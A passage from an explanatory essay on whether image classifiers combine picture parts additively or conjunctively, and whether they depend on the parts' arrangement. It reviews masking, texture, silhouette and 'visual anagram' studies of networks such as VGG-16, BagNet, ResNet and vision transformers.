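The test is a good idea, but correlation is the wrong way to score it. Suppose three squares form a pure conjunction, worth 2 points in one photograph, 4 in another and 6 in a third. Hiding all three squares lowers the scores by 2, 4 and 6. Hiding any one of them lowers the scores by the same amounts, so the separate drops add up to 6, 12 and 18. The correlation is 1, although no part of any score is additive. A high correlation therefore rules out irregular interactions but not a conjunction of the same size and kind in every picture. Reporting the average difference between the joint drop and the sum of the separate drops would detect both.

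The difference between the drops also equals the sum of all the OR effects that involve two or more of the hidden squares, because those effects are measured with everything else visible. The test gives little information about AND effects on nearly blank pictures, so its results do not really conflict with the salient interactions that Zhang and colleagues found in VGG-16, where many of the blocks were next to each other and the output score was the log odds.

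Brendel and Bethge found more direct support for their view by masking the hundred 8×8-pixel squares, about 13% of the picture, that mattered most to BagNet-17. This lowered VGG-16's average probability for the leading class to 0.15, slightly lower than masking the squares chosen by any of four attribution methods with full access to VGG-16. In ResNet-152 the probability fell only to 0.37. VGG-16 seems to depend heavily on the same small patches as a network that can't combine distant ones, while deeper networks seem to depend on them less.

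Brendel and Bethge also scrambled pictures by turning them into textures, which keeps the local patterns but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. The small drop partly comes from the method, which builds the textures by matching a network's internal features. They note that the method fails for ResNet and DenseNet networks.

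### Present, and in the right place

BagNet ignores both joint effects between distant patches and the patches' arrangement, but a classifier can be sensitive to either one without the other. Suppose four classifiers score a face for eyes, nose and mouth. Two are the additive and conjunctive classifiers from the first section, which count each part wherever it appears in the picture. The other two count a part only if it is in its usual place. In the scrambled face, all three parts are visible, but each is where another should be.

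| Classifier | Normal face | Normal face, mouth masked | Scrambled face | AND effect of the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, parts anywhere | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Additive, parts in place | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Conjunctive, parts anywhere | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Conjunctive, parts in place | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Masking a normal face separates additive classifiers from conjunctive ones. It can't separate classifiers that accept the parts anywhere from those that require them in place, because the visible parts stay where they were. An AND effect of 6 for eyes, nose and mouth is therefore evidence that the classifier requires the three parts to be present together, but not that it requires them to form a face. Scrambling tests whether the parts must be in place, but it can't separate additive classifiers from conjunctive ones, so a classifier that accepts a scrambled face may still have strong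 AND-interactions.

Studies of shape in neural networks are mostly about arrangement, and the early ones disagreed. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained on natural photographs become sensitive to small shape differences and predict many human shape judgements. Two years later, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* concluded that such networks use pieces of contour and "do not appear to represent global shape at all". Both can be right, since a network may detect a small change in a contour without using the whole outline.

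Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, tested this with silhouettes of animals. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, which keeps nearly all the local contours but changes how they are arranged relative to each other. These "Frankenstein" animals confused people but not the convolutional networks. The networks behaved like the classifiers in the table that accept parts anywhere. The experiment doesn't show whether the networks were additive or conjunctive, so it is not evidence against AND-interactions.

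Some neurons in InceptionV1 do depend on how parts are arranged. The car neuron responds to windows above wheels, and the network has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which later layers combine. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could instead have responded to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also mention more direct pathways that skip the left–right distinction. A network may therefore have neurons that depend on arrangement and still label a scrambled animal correctly, if enough of the score comes from other pathways.

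### Anagrams made of picture patches

More recent networks are much better at using the arrangement of an image's parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, each pair built from the same 16 square patches in two different orders. One order might show a wolf and the other an elephant. At each step, the program combined two corrections, one for each order, until both orders looked right.

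A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals or objects correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. A network that responds only to which patches are present, even one with many AND-interactions among them, gives both pictures the same answer and gets no credit. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, including these three vision transformers:

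| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Both pictures correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled photographs | 76.35 | 23.61 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Matching pictures with text | 74.96 | 77.78 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 84.1 | 61.11 |

The best models came close to human performance, and BagNets stayed near chance. A BagNet patch can straddle the border between two squares, and these borders differ between the two pictures, but the BagNet scores show that the borders evidently aren't enough to solve the task. The 2018 conclusion that networks don't represent global shape therefore doesn't apply to the best models of 2025, although it may still describe many older ones.

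The gap between the first two models is striking because their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same, but their training data may explain some of it. The generator's instructions specified paintings with a black paint texture on a grey background, and a model trained to match pictures with text probably had more paintings in its training data than one trained only on labelled photographs. A model that can't recognise a painted wolf fails the pair however well it handles arrangement. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 72 pairs, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

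Doshi and colleagues compared their anagram score with an older measure, shape-versus-texture bias, which uses pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Training on pictures with altered textures and training against adversarial attacks both raised this bias but hardly changed the anagram score. The bias is a relative measure, so it rises when a network gets worse at using texture, even if it gets no better at using shape.

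A high anagram score is not evidence of AND-interactions either, because the "additive, parts in place" classifier depends on arrangement but has no joint effects. A trained network is unlikely to work exactly like this, since objects' positions vary between photographs, but the scores can't rule it out.

Doshi and colleagues tested whether the patches have to interact by restricting attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between patches. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into 256 patches. In one layer at a time, the researchers let each patch receive information only from neighbours within one or two steps, or only from patches further away. Restricting a middle layer to close neighbours lowered the anagram score sharply, while restricting it to distant patches made little difference. The restriction to close neighbours had a smaller effect in ViT-B/16, which had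 a low score to begin with.

This places much of the computation in the middle layers, which is more specific than the entire network but far less specific than a neuron. However, the comparison between near and far is not quite fair, because few patches count as near. A patch in the middle of the picture has only 5 patches within one step and 13 within two, counting itself. Allowing only nearby patches therefore removes at least 95% of what the patch could receive, while blocking them removes at most about 5%. Letting each patch receive information from 13 randomly chosen patches would show whether distance matters or only the number of patches. Other layers also kept their full attention, so they may have supplied the missing local information.

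Anagrams could also connect these results to the interaction measurements. With only sixteen patches, it is practical to run the network on every masked state of both orders in a pair. If the "wolf" score has the same AND effects in both orders, the network responds only to which patches are present. If a set of patches has a large effect in the wolf order and none in the elephant order, the network also responds to how the patches are arranged.
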